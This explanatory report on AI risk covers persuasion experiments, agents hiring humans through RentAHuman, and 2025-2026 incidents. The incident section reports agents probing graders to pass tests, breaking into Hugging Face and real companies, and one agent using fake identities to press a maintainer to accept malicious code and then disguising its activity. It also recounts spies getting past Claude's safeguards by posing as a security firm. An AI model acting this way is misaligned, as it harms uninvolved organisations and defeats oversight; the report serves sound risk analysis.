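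The debaters doing the persuading had all reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of research and competed for a top prize of £1,000, so they had good reasons to try hard. The team also ran a separate tournament with 1,154 members of the public and invited roughly the best tenth to take part.

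| Persuader | Number | Average shift in opinion, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 |
| Best performers from the tournament | 87 | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 |
| Some of the same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 |
| AI | | about 13 to 14 |

Of the participants who had opposed the position they heard, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person. The debaters received eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but their improvement was so small that it could be due to chance. When Hackenburg and colleagues estimated each person's ability separately, no estimate exceeded the AI average.

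The AI's advantage came mainly from volume. Its messages averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while a debater took 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the team held the AI to roughly human length and speed, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters. For both people and AI, the number of claims predicted well how much opinions moved, whether or not the claims were accurate. Participants were bad at spotting false claims. Their sense that a partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were wrong.

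AI systems write faster than people, though this is a less sinister skill than finding each person's psychological weak point. The experiment may overstate the difference, because it stopped the human persuaders from pasting in prepared text or typing while they waited for a reply, both of which a campaign worker could do. The lead might also shrink in speech, because 294 words take about two minutes to hear.

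Most of the change in opinion didn't last. In September 2026 the team questioned 2,782 of the participants again, usually about ten months after their conversations. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero.

### Getting someone to act once

People often hold opinions without acting on them, so Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 UK adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, participants had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition. A conversation of about seven minutes with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage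 points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

The versions of the AI that changed opinions most weren't the ones that collected the most extra signatures. Across 15 versions in the first experiment, the correlation between the two effects was only 0.05. In the second experiment, a version that concentrated on facts about the issue raised signing by 16.2 points, the smallest increase among eight versions. The version with the largest increase, 23.7 points, could combine several techniques, such as helping people plan how they would act and asking for small commitments before larger ones.

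Conversations changed the opinions of people who had disagreed with the petition, but mostly won signatures from people who had already supported it. A system that needed helpers might therefore do better to look for people who already sympathised with a cause than to convert its opponents. This also makes the opinion studies a poor guide to how many people an AI could get to act.

For the fourth experiment in the June preprint, Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised money for Save the Children from 2016 to 2023. Participants talked with a canvasser or with Claude Opus 4.6, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

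The AI was therefore more than three times as effective, but that ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The gap of about 15 pence is better established (95% interval: 11 to 18). The AI increased the share of people who gave anything by only 6 percentage points more than the canvassers did. Since nobody could give more than £1, extra donors can account for at most 6 pence of the gap, and the rest must come from larger gifts.

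The canvassers also had to type, although their job is usually to talk. Their firm raised £824,297 for the charity from 22,583 donors over several years, or about £36 each. Persuading people to give that much of their own money is much harder than persuading them to give away pennies they received minutes earlier. When the team gave participants another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much participants donated.

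### What the sceptics say

Ben Tappin worked on all three studies Hackenburg led, but he doubts that persuasive AI will have a large effect on the public. In *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, he argues that a message's effect depends on how many people it reaches as well as how persuasive each of them finds it. Experiments avoid the problem of reaching people because they pay participants for their attention.

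Chen and colleagues tried to measure how hard it is to get that attention. They bought advertisements on Meta's platforms that offered people $1 to talk to a chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw them, 73 wrote it at least two messages, which is less than 1%. If a campaign showed the same advertisement to half of American adults, and each conversation had the lasting effect of 5 percentage points seen in the experiment, it would gain

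130,000,000 × (73 ÷ 8,253) × 0.05 ≈ 57,000 supporters

Chen and colleagues estimate that persuading one voter costs $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with video advertisements. They assumed that a chatbot works as well in real life as in the experiment, but that an advertisement works only 1% as well. The 1% was the lowest guess from the 12 experts they asked. With the median guess of 14%, advertisements would cost about $7 per voter persuaded, far less than a chatbot.

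*Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026), a preprint, argues more broadly against expecting a transformation, because most people will go on following little political news and lasting changes in public opinion will remain difficult at scale. Campaigns can partly overcome this inattention by contacting people first instead of waiting for them to seek out a chatbot, though voters can still ignore the messages. Javaid (2026), in *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, reports that companies are training bots to text thousands of voters at once in the style of a candidate.

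These arguments are strong when applied to elections but much weaker against the possibility Bengio describes, in which a system needs only a few helpers. A response rate under 1% would be enough if the system could contact many thousands of people. Opinions drifting back within months wouldn't matter if the helper acted the same day. Someone who receives a private message may also hear only one side, whereas rival campaigns in an election answer each other's arguments.

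Other objections apply to recruitment as well as elections. Participants had agreed to take part in research and had little reason to fear that a request would harm anyone. In the June preprint, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's lead over human persuaders held in 45 of 49 groups, but all the groups consisted of people who volunteer for online studies. The stakes were also low, and someone who signs a petition against nuclear weapons after a friendly chat may refuse if the same chatbot asks them to break into an office. People may also trust a friend or a doctor much more than a stranger, and these experiments compared AI only with strangers.

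### Repeated acts, and acts people would refuse

A helper in a serious plan might have to act for weeks. The petition experiments included one test of persistence, in which participants could click up to 100 times to raise more money for a cause. A conversation with the AI added 2.3 clicks on average, but the effect was not statistically significant without one of the eight petitions. The donation experiment came closer to testing whether people would act again later. Its follow-up gave them another chance to donate, and the original conversation made no detectable difference.

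Both tests followed a single conversation. A system that wrote to someone every day might keep renewing its influence, and Chen and colleagues expect chatbots to become more persuasive as people come to trust them. The persuasion experiments above didn't test this. Testing it would require a study in which the same people talked to an AI over several weeks and received a new request each time.

None of these experiments tried to trick people into doing something they would have refused had they understood it, and researchers could hardly test this with a harmful act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues used causes that participants could read about, and told everyone afterwards what the experiment was for. The CAPTCHA exercise comes closer, but it is a single case. Researchers could learn more by asking people to do a harmless task that looks suspicious, such as passing on a file marked confidential,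 then explaining the deception afterwards. This would show how many people refuse or report the request, which matters most for whether a secret plan could survive.

### Jobs that agents advertise

A client offering a job that looks ordinary only has to persuade people that they'll be paid. RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents advertise tasks and pay people to do them. Within two weeks, the site reported 539,000 registered workers and 4.8 million visits (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026, *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*).

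There was far less work than this suggests. Mehta and Deshkumar downloaded the public listings on 20 February and found 303. The homepage advertised 12,049 "bounties", the site's word for tasks, but that was the total number of workers wanted across the 303 listings. A single request for 500 people to follow a social media account counted as 500 bounties.

Many of the clients were also human. In February, 99 of the 303 listings arrived through channels meant for software. People can use those channels too, and programs can use the ordinary website, so the figure doesn't measure how many agents were acting on their own. One account, called "Cursor Agent" after a coding assistant, posted what looked like parts of a larger job. YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, examined 779 task listings from 31 May, nearly all on RentAHuman, and found that 72 carried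 a label naming an agent or bot as the client. Those 72 came from only 20 displayed names. Even that label is unreliable, since nearly every listing in February was labelled "human", including all 99 from the software channels.

There is even less evidence of finished work. Of the 37 listings marked as completed in February, 35 recorded no hired worker. Mehta and Deshkumar state that 295 of the 303 listings were at least partly filled, but this conflicts with their own count of only 85 that were assigned, completed or partly filled. The 295 are probably individual places, about 2% of the 12,049 on offer. One of the two researchers applied for a job, followed an Instagram page as the listing required and sent a screenshot as proof, but nobody accepted the application or paid.

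By the end of May, clients had cancelled 531 of the 981 listings that YeckehZaare collected. A listing can end for many reasons, so this isn't a failure rate, and the study didn't track whether anyone did the work. Two rival websites had one listing between them.

Workers, however, were plentiful. The 303 listings in February attracted 50,953 applications, although the median pay was only $25. This is the best support in these studies for Bengio's view that people would work for a client without knowing whether it was human. Many were apparently also willing to do tasks in the physical world, since almost half of the May listings required this. In about 31% of those listings, the client asked for proof of the worker's identity, but the worker had no reliable way to find out who or what the client was.

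Mehta and Deshkumar found some plainly abusive jobs, in which clients wanted people to open accounts for them, pose as someone else or gather information about a place. They had direct evidence of people behind such listings but only hints of agents acting beyond their instructions, so these cases are better evidence of misuse than of misalignment. Seven simple screening rules would have caught 52 listings with one false alarm, but the website had no such screening.

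Screening is much harder when each job looks innocent. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, argues that filters need to consider what harmless-looking tasks could accomplish together. Even with such filters, a client could spread the tasks over several websites so that no single site received them all. The review also warns that researchers must repeat the RentAHuman measurements elsewhere before anyone can generalise about how common abuse is.

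## What AI systems have done outside the test setting

The experiments on persuasion used volunteers and requests that could do little harm. Since September 2025, AI systems have also acted on companies and people who hadn't agreed to take part. Three of the cases below began as cybersecurity tests, but the agents reached real computers and, in one case, tried to manipulate real people. In a separate case, spies directed the AI, and in the last, users campaigned to keep a model available. Bengio claims that a system can act through people, so the most relevant detail in each case is whether the people involved were targets, directed the AI, helped it or stopped it.

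### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent attacks a piece of software to retrieve a secret code. Nobody told them to attack the company. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone, without internet access.

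Many of the agents had tasks they couldn't solve. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never correctly answered 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed were among those 198. On 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a request for help in a software store that the other agents could reach, and others soon replied. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a joint project with the safety group Redwood Research, found that by 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

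The attack gained the agents nothing. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to generate the secret codes. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed a grader would reject any code they hadn't obtained in the intended way, so they spent days looking for a way to fool it. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check how the codes were obtained, so the agents could have submitted them and passed.

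Accounts of the agents' motive differ. Fortune (2026) reported in late July that they were looking for answers to the test, and OpenAI still describes looking up solutions as a primary motive. METR used an AI system to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classified the main motive as learning about the grader for about 60% of them, and as finding solutions or records of other agents' attempts for about 30%. METR didn't have time to check the classifications carefully and says the two motives were often hard to tell apart. On either account, the agents were using Hugging Face to try to pass a test.

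This is evidence for part of the argument about instrumental goals. Of the 100 agents, 66 showed interest in getting credentials or computing infrastructure that the group could share, though no task required either. Thorstad had objected that a goal's usefulness doesn't show that an agent will pursue it, but these agents did pursue useful goals. His stronger objection still stands, because breaking into a company to pass a test is far from disempowering humanity.

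Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One refused to join because it considered the activity malicious. Another asked the others whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, and dropped the idea when one of them vetoed it as social engineering. But ethical concerns rarely stopped them. One agent reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, but none of the 700 did, perhaps partly because they saw no easy way to. A secret plan that relies on hundreds of people, by contrast, will probably leak.

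The agents also took advantage of their numbers. They shared discoveries through messages, whereas copies in training do so by averaging weights. An agent running out of computing budget gave its notes to another with the same task, and some agents sacrificed their own chance of passing to run experiments for the group. METR thinks the group did things that a single agent of similar ability couldn't have done, even if it ran for a very long time. The agents also interfered with each other, and METR didn't see them find a general method of fooling the grader.

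Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July and announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and OpenAI connected it to the break-in the next day. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, writes that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and found that Hugging Face had already done so. By then the agents had also gained full control of a cluster of OpenAI's research computers.

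Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs that could have alerted it earlier to the incident, which it now calls a "warning shot". One of its teams saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July didn't know about the board.

People may also have helped the agents without knowing it. The agents used passwords and keys that users had left exposed on the internet, and a few got access to restricted datasets just by requesting it. One agent made its request from a stolen account that looked well established, to improve its chances of approval.

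### The maintainer who refused

Later that month, agents that the UK's AISI was testing tried to manipulate people directly. AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, who approve changes, then created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged it, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. The maintainer refused the code. The agent also sent messages and files to other people. A member of the public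 who suspected the code was malicious opened it in a secure, isolated environment.

The maintainer's refusal supports both sides of the argument. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, yet it worked out that it needed a person's approval and tried to get that approval by fraud. In the 2023 CAPTCHA test, by contrast, the testers had given GPT-4 the means to hire a worker. The AISI case is therefore the best evidence so far that a system may look for human intermediaries on its own initiative.

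But the attempt failed because a maintainer did their job, which includes looking for bad code. The people who signed petitions in the persuasion experiments, by contrast, had little reason to be suspicious.

We can't tell from one refusal how often maintainers would refuse. Even if 95% would, an agent that approached 50 of them would have a 92% chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) of finding at least one who accepted, assuming that their decisions were independent and no refusal exposed the agent. The second assumption is hard to meet, since maintainers can warn each other. AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

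AISI can't yet say when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people, or how far it thought the situation was fictional. Errors in some of the instructions also led agents to believe that the task had no legitimate solution. These errors can't be the whole explanation, because agents behaved similarly in some runs where they had everything they needed. AISI had given the agents open internet access and hadn't told them to leave people alone, because it hadn't thought it needed to.

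AISI noticed the activity on 28 July, three days after it began, when its security team saw unusual data leaving a test system. It ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. Scientific American reports that AISI planned an independent review by METR and declined to give interviews.

### Companies that didn't notice

After OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports six runs, the earliest from April, in which Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the testing company Irregular.

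Each of the three models reacted differently to signs that its target was real.

- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that happened to share its name with the fictional target. It took credentials and gained access to several hundred rows of data. In all four it recognised that the company was real, and in all four it carried on.
- Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems in about an hour, and used stolen credentials to get further into one security company. It had reasoned that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the date on the computers was 2026.
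- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one company. When it realised that the company was real, it stopped.

Mythos 5 also shows that a small practical obstacle can hold up an agent. To publish its package, it needed an account, which required an email address, and the first email providers it tried required a phone number. It tried and failed to get money for a number, then eventually found a provider that didn't require one. A human helper could have solved the problem in a minute, but Anthropic doesn't mention Mythos 5 looking for one.

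The people at these organisations were targets, and most didn't know anything had happened. When Anthropic published its findings, it had reached two of them, and neither had noticed the break-in. The models had used basic methods, such as guessing weak passwords. This supports Bengio's view that a system can do damage without superhuman ability if it finds someone with poor defences.

Fortune wrote that the models "broke out" of their test environment. Anthropic says the models didn't try to escape and used a connection it had left open by mistake. It considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That is a fair description of how the attacks began, because a model that believes it is in an exercise has good reason to treat what it finds as part of the exercise.

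It is less convincing for what happened next. Anthropic says that the models that carried on after recognising that a system was real assumed it was part of the challenge. But it also reports that Opus 4.7 reasoned this way in only two of the four runs, and concedes that Mythos 5 went further than it ideally should have. Anthropic is somewhat encouraged that its newest model was the one that stopped, but rightly warns against drawing conclusions from three incidents that differed in so many ways.

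### The people who directed an attack

People directed the earliest of the attacks. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude, and in November it published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). According to a summary of the report by the law firm Paul, Weiss, a group that Anthropic believes was sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude to try to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. The attackers got around Claude's safeguards by convincing it that it was working for a security firm testing its clients' defences.

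People therefore lied to an AI to get its help, the reverse of the deception Bengio describes. The attackers had a harmful goal and used Claude for labour. Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the operation independently. If that figure measures labour, the same number of people could run five to ten times as many attacks. But the remaining 10% to 20% may include the most important decisions, such as whom to attack.

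Both the estimate and the identification of the attackers come from Anthropic, and outsiders can't easily check either. AI has also been used for crime and espionage in other cases. Anthropic labels this group GTG-1002. A malware research library lists 37 labels of the same kind under another misuse report that Anthropic published in September 2026, though the labels don't show how serious each case was.

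### The users who campaigned for GPT-4o

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users objected. Some had come to think of GPT-4o as a friend, while others just preferred its style. Within days, OpenAI restored it for paying customers. Users campaigned again in early 2026, when OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, but this time the company retired it anyway.

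Bengio had predicted that people who depend on an AI system might resist switching it off. These GPT-4o users did resist, and for a while they succeeded. GPT-4o is not known to have planned the campaign, but people who become attached to a model can defend it even if the model has no goal of staying in use.

The campaign shows that an AI system can have willing supporters, but not that they would help it do harm. The users asked openly for something harmless, and they might have felt differently about a model they knew to be dangerous. People also defend products they like, even ones that can't persuade anybody. When Coca-Cola replaced its recipe in 1985, customers protested until the company brought the old one back less than three months later.

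### How the cases bear on the five reasons

| Case | What people did | Reason it supports most |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Were targets, then defended themselves | Digital systems have advantages over brains |
| AISI's tests | Were targets, and one refused the malicious code | A system can act through people |
| Anthropic's tests | Were targets, mostly without noticing | A system can do harm without surpassing people at everything |
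| Espionage campaign | Directed the AI | The same, by way of misuse |
| GPT-4o | Helped keep a model available | A system can act through people |

None of these cases includes a person who knowingly did something harmful because an AI had asked. The two most relevant to Bengio's claim about human intermediaries each match only part of it. In AISI's tests, an agent sought help with something harmful but didn't get it. In the GPT-4o campaign, people helped a model that hadn't sought their help, and the cause was harmless.

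The cases provide little evidence about when superhuman AI will arrive. People directed the attacks in 2025, and agents carried out attacks without direction ten months later, but the models and circumstances were too different for this to count as a trend. An incident also can't establish how much weight a small chance of catastrophe deserves.

Bengio's claim that present and future harms belong on one spectrum has more support. Real organisations lost data to AI agents in 2026, and ordinary defences would have helped. AISI recommends basic security and careful checks of code from outsiders, and both also protect against human criminals.

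### What incidents can and can't show

An incident can prove that a behaviour is possible. As of July 2026, there is a known case of an AI agent deceiving a stranger without being told to. But to estimate how often something happens, we also need to know how many times it could have happened, and the answer depends heavily on what we count.

Anthropic's six runs out of 141,006 are about one in 23,500. AISI's ten out of 122 are about one in 12, almost 2,000 times the rate. Anthropic's total includes every run in which a model could have obtained internet access, while AISI deliberately opened the internet for one difficult challenge and used different models. AISI's runs also weren't independent, because one agent left public instructions that later agents found and used. Neither figure measures how often an agent would do such things in ordinary use.

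The Hugging Face incident has the same problem. Among the agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in. But these agents had already found the board and were mostly looking for ways to cheat. Most of the tens of thousands of other agents in the same experiments never used the board.

All three organisations had also switched off some of the safeguards that protect the public versions of their models. Anthropic says its usual safeguards would have blocked what its models did, and METR thinks OpenAI's would probably have blocked many of the actions in the Hugging Face attack. This is a good reason not to expect the same behaviour from a chatbot on someone's phone, although the spies in 2025 got past Claude's safeguards by lying. The safeguards offer less reassurance about the companies' own systems, where these incidents took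 place, or about open-weight models, whose users can remove them.

The tests were badly set up, with impossible tasks, wrong instructions and an internet connection that nobody knew about. These faults make it hard to tell how much of the behaviour came from the model and how much from the situation. But workplaces also contain impossible tasks and misconfigured computers, and an agent that behaves well only when its operators make no mistakes isn't safe to use.

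The incidents also don't show that such behaviour scales up to a catastrophe. No deaths have been reported. METR found that agents in the Hugging Face attack rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, as opposed to automatic checks. METR's investigation did not cover whether the agents would have done something much worse under other circumstances, but The Decoder reports that METR thinks independent investigators should ask that question.

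METR and OpenAI had agreed on that scope. OpenAI alone chose the dates, which left out the earlier message boards and the later takeover of its own computers. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's findings. METR's staff spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts. METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It acknowledges considering how its choices might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in, but it stands by its conclusions.

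The record may be unreliable. At least 96 transcripts contained false outputs that agents had inserted while they practised fooling the grader. All the examples METR noticed were small and obvious tests, but it could have missed subtler ones. The text was also far too long for three people to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. It tended to adopt the agents' point of view, and METR can't rule out that it misled them. METR's conclusions about the agents' motives are therefore less certain than its count of their messages.

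Companies can only disclose what they find, and they may describe it in a way that suits them. Anthropic's own post lists several ways its incidents compare well with OpenAI's. Anthropic found those incidents only because OpenAI's announcement prompted it to look. The law firm Lowenstein says that two disclosures in nine days don't establish an industry pattern. The July cluster may partly reflect a sudden interest in searching old records, which would mean that similar incidents had previously gone unnoticed.

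Researchers could measure how often agents behave like this by running the same models many times and changing one condition at a time, such as whether the task has a solution or whether the instructions forbid contact with outsiders. METR couldn't do this for the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and says its own researchers can't use it either. METR did have the agents' transcripts and messages, and it spoke with nine OpenAI researchers.

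## How a small or disputed chance of catastrophe bears on action

Governments and companies must decide how to respond to catastrophic risk long before anyone can measure it. Bengio's third reason for concern is that even a small chance of catastrophe deserves serious attention because so much is at stake. His FAQ includes a formula for estimating that chance.

### Bengio's formula

Bengio asks readers to judge four statements rather than guess the chance of catastrophe directly. All four assume that society and regulation don't change in any relevant way.

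- A: Within ten years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI at a price that a midsize company can afford.
- B: If A is true, someone will deliberately tell such a system to do something catastrophic.
- C: If A is true, someone will give such a system instructions that make it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, for example by giving it a strong goal of self-preservation.
- D: If A happens, followed by B or C, existing defences will still protect us from catastrophe.

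If PA, PB, PC and PD are the probabilities of these statements, then

risk = PA × [1 − (1 − PB) × (1 − PC)] × (1 − PD)

The part in square brackets is the chance that at least one of B and C happens. Suppose someone answers 0.8, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9. The chance that neither B nor C happens is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so the chance of at least one is 0.7. Defences fail with probability 0.1, so the risk is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.1, or 5.6%.

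Raising PD, the probability that our defences work, from 0.9 to 0.99 cuts the risk from 5.6% to 0.56%. Two people who are both "very confident" in our defences can therefore give estimates of the risk that differ by a factor of ten. If PD stayed at 0.9 and we were certain that someone would misuse the system, the risk would rise only from 5.6% to 8%.

Bengio adds that restricting access by a factor of 1,000 would reduce the risk by almost as much. If the 0.7 comes from a large number of people acting independently, a thousandth as many would have a 1 − 0.3^(1/1000) chance of causing B or C, or about 0.12%. That is roughly 580 times lower. But the few organisations that kept access would probably run far more copies than an average user, so the reduction could be much smaller.

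Nobody knows the four probabilities, so Bengio suggests polling experts, calculating the risk from each expert's answers and averaging the results. This can give a very different number from averaging the answers for each probability first and then multiplying the averages.

| | Superhuman AI within ten years | B or C happens | Defences fail | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried expert | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 36% |
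| Sceptic | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.04% |
| Average answers | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.26 | 6.5% |

The average of the two experts' risks is 18%, nearly three times the 6.5% that comes from multiplying their average answers. If each expert is equally likely to be right, 18% is the correct figure. Multiplying the averages understates the risk here because the same person gave the high answer every time. It can also overstate the risk, if the people who think superhuman AI is near are the ones who trust our defences.

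The 18% comes almost entirely from the worried expert and would hardly have changed if the sceptic had answered zero. An average from such a poll therefore mostly reflects how many people are very worried and how worried they are.

### What can go wrong when people multiply

Engineers have long estimated the chance of rare disasters at nuclear plants and in spaceflight by breaking them into steps. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) applies the method to AI, for example by multiplying the chance that a dangerous capability exists, the chance that someone then misuses it, and the chance that harm follows.

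The probabilities can be multiplied only if each one assumes that the earlier steps have happened. Answering D therefore requires imagining a world where superhuman AI exists and someone has given it a harmful goal, which is much harder than thinking about today's defences against today's AI. The formula also treats B and C as independent, although the carelessness that allows one would probably allow the other. In the example, the risk would be 4% if C happened only when B did, and 7.2% if the two never happened together. This error is small compared with the effect of PD.

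The statements are also loosely worded. "Existing defensive measures" could mean the defences we have now or those we will have when the system arrives, and someone who expects defences to improve a lot might answer 0.5 on one reading and 0.99 on the other. Statement A covers only systems that a midsize company can afford, so it leaves out a system that only one giant company can run. Such a system could also do harm, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 belonged to OpenAI.

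The philosopher Joe Carlsmith used a longer chain to estimate the risk that AI systems seeking power would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gave these probabilities, each assuming the earlier steps:

- It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that plans, understands power and outperforms the best people at some important tasks (65%).
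- There are strong incentives to build it (80%).
- Systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use (40%).
- Some systems in use seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina (65%).
- The problem grows until nearly everyone permanently loses power (40%).
- This counts as an existential catastrophe (95%).

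The product is about 5%, and it ranged from about 1% to 40% when he tried low and high answers. By May 2022, his estimate had risen above 10%.

Carlsmith points out that long chains of steps can bias the estimate downwards, because people are reluctant to call any step nearly certain. If nobody gives any step more than 95%, a chain of twenty steps can't exceed 36%, even if every step is certain to happen. People may also fail to adjust their estimates for later steps to what the earlier steps imply. And a catastrophe might happen by a route that skips one of the steps, so he considers his 5% a lower bound for this kind of disaster.

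Shorter chains have the opposite problem, because one vague step can hide several things that all have to go wrong. Carlsmith also got about 5% from a version with three steps, but he deliberately kept his answers consistent, so this isn't an independent check. He warns that most of the people he talks to about AI risk were already worried about it, which may push his numbers up.

The formula is more useful for locating disagreements than for measuring the risk. If two people get 5.6% and 0.56% and find that they differ only on D, they can stop arguing about when superhuman AI will arrive and discuss defences.

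### AI defenders against AI attackers

A hostile AI system might face stronger defences than those of 2023, because the people opposing it would also have powerful AI, perhaps more of it. The argument is that if most people mean well, good AI systems should outnumber bad ones and defeat them.

Bengio replied in 2024 that an owner's good intentions don't guarantee that an AI will behave well, and that the larger side doesn't win every conflict. Some weapons favour whoever strikes first. An attacker could develop a disease in secret and release it everywhere at once, while defenders would still have to find a cure. Human attackers have mostly avoided such weapons for fear of catching the disease themselves, a risk an AI wouldn't face.

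In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor take their main example from software. They argue that automatic tools for finding software faults have been "superhuman" for years. Anyone can download these tools, including criminals, but they have mostly helped defenders, who can test their own systems first and have better access to them. Still, 15-year-olds could for a while bring down leading shopping websites, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to put schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk.

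Both examples are fair, but the balance between offence and defence differs between their fields. A company can fix a software fault once and send the fix to millions of computers overnight, whereas a new vaccine has to go through trials and then reach billions of people. Narayanan and Kapoor propose stopping biological attacks earlier, by screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials. That should work against anyone who has to buy from screened suppliers.

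Defenders also need time to find and repair faults. Suppose an AI at some level of skill can attack a power grid, defenders need AI two months more advanced to find all the faults, and repairs take another six months. The grid is then exposed for eight months. If defenders get the same AI six months before attackers do, the exposure falls to two months. In AISI's hacking tests, leading open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to seven months, so this kind of head start is realistic but short.

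Bengio worries more that a breakthrough could suddenly put one system so far ahead that the number of weaker systems on our side wouldn't matter. He compares the people in charge of such a system to people holding dynamite, and wants a committee rather than one person to decide what to ask of it. So far, rivals have usually caught up with a leading model within months, which is evidence against a lasting lead. That evidence would be weaker if AI took over most AI research, because a lead of a few months might then amount to years' worth of progress.

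Gradual progress would also give people more chances to react to smaller disasters. Carlsmith gives the example of nuclear accidents, after which countries such as the United States built far less nuclear power than they might have. But a misaligned system might behave well until it was strong enough to resist correction, and then the early failures that usually prompt new rules might never happen.

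Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that such a system would get that far. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it stole them, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone gave it an important job. Careful companies do introduce products this way, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during a test, before anyone had trusted them with a job.

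### Expected harm

The usual argument for acting on a small risk is based on expected loss, which is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. A 0.1% chance that all 8 billion people die is an expected loss of 8 million lives, about as many as die from all causes worldwide in seven weeks. This figure is an average over many such gambles, each of which would kill either everyone or nobody.

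Expected harm doesn't by itself tell a government what to do, because a precaution is worth only the risk it removes. Suppose that advanced AI could prevent a tenth of the roughly 60 million deaths each year, so that delaying it by a year would cost 6 million lives. The delay would break even if it reduced the chance of extinction by

6,000,000 ÷ 8,000,000,000 = 0.00075, or 0.075 percentage points

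Someone who puts the risk at 5% could reasonably believe that a year of safety research would achieve this, but someone who puts it at one in a million could not, because removing the entire risk would save only 8,000 expected lives. The calculation leaves out freedom, wealth and future generations, but it shows why people who agree about the value of life can disagree about whether to slow AI development.

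The philosopher Huw Price argues in *Big bang, low bar* (2024) that, as a rule of thumb, the more disastrous a failure would be, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. He gives the example of the Space Shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned about the cold. NASA's management said it aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while its engineers thought the real risk was about 1 in 100. Two of the Shuttle's 135 missions ended in disaster, so the engineers' estimate was much closer.

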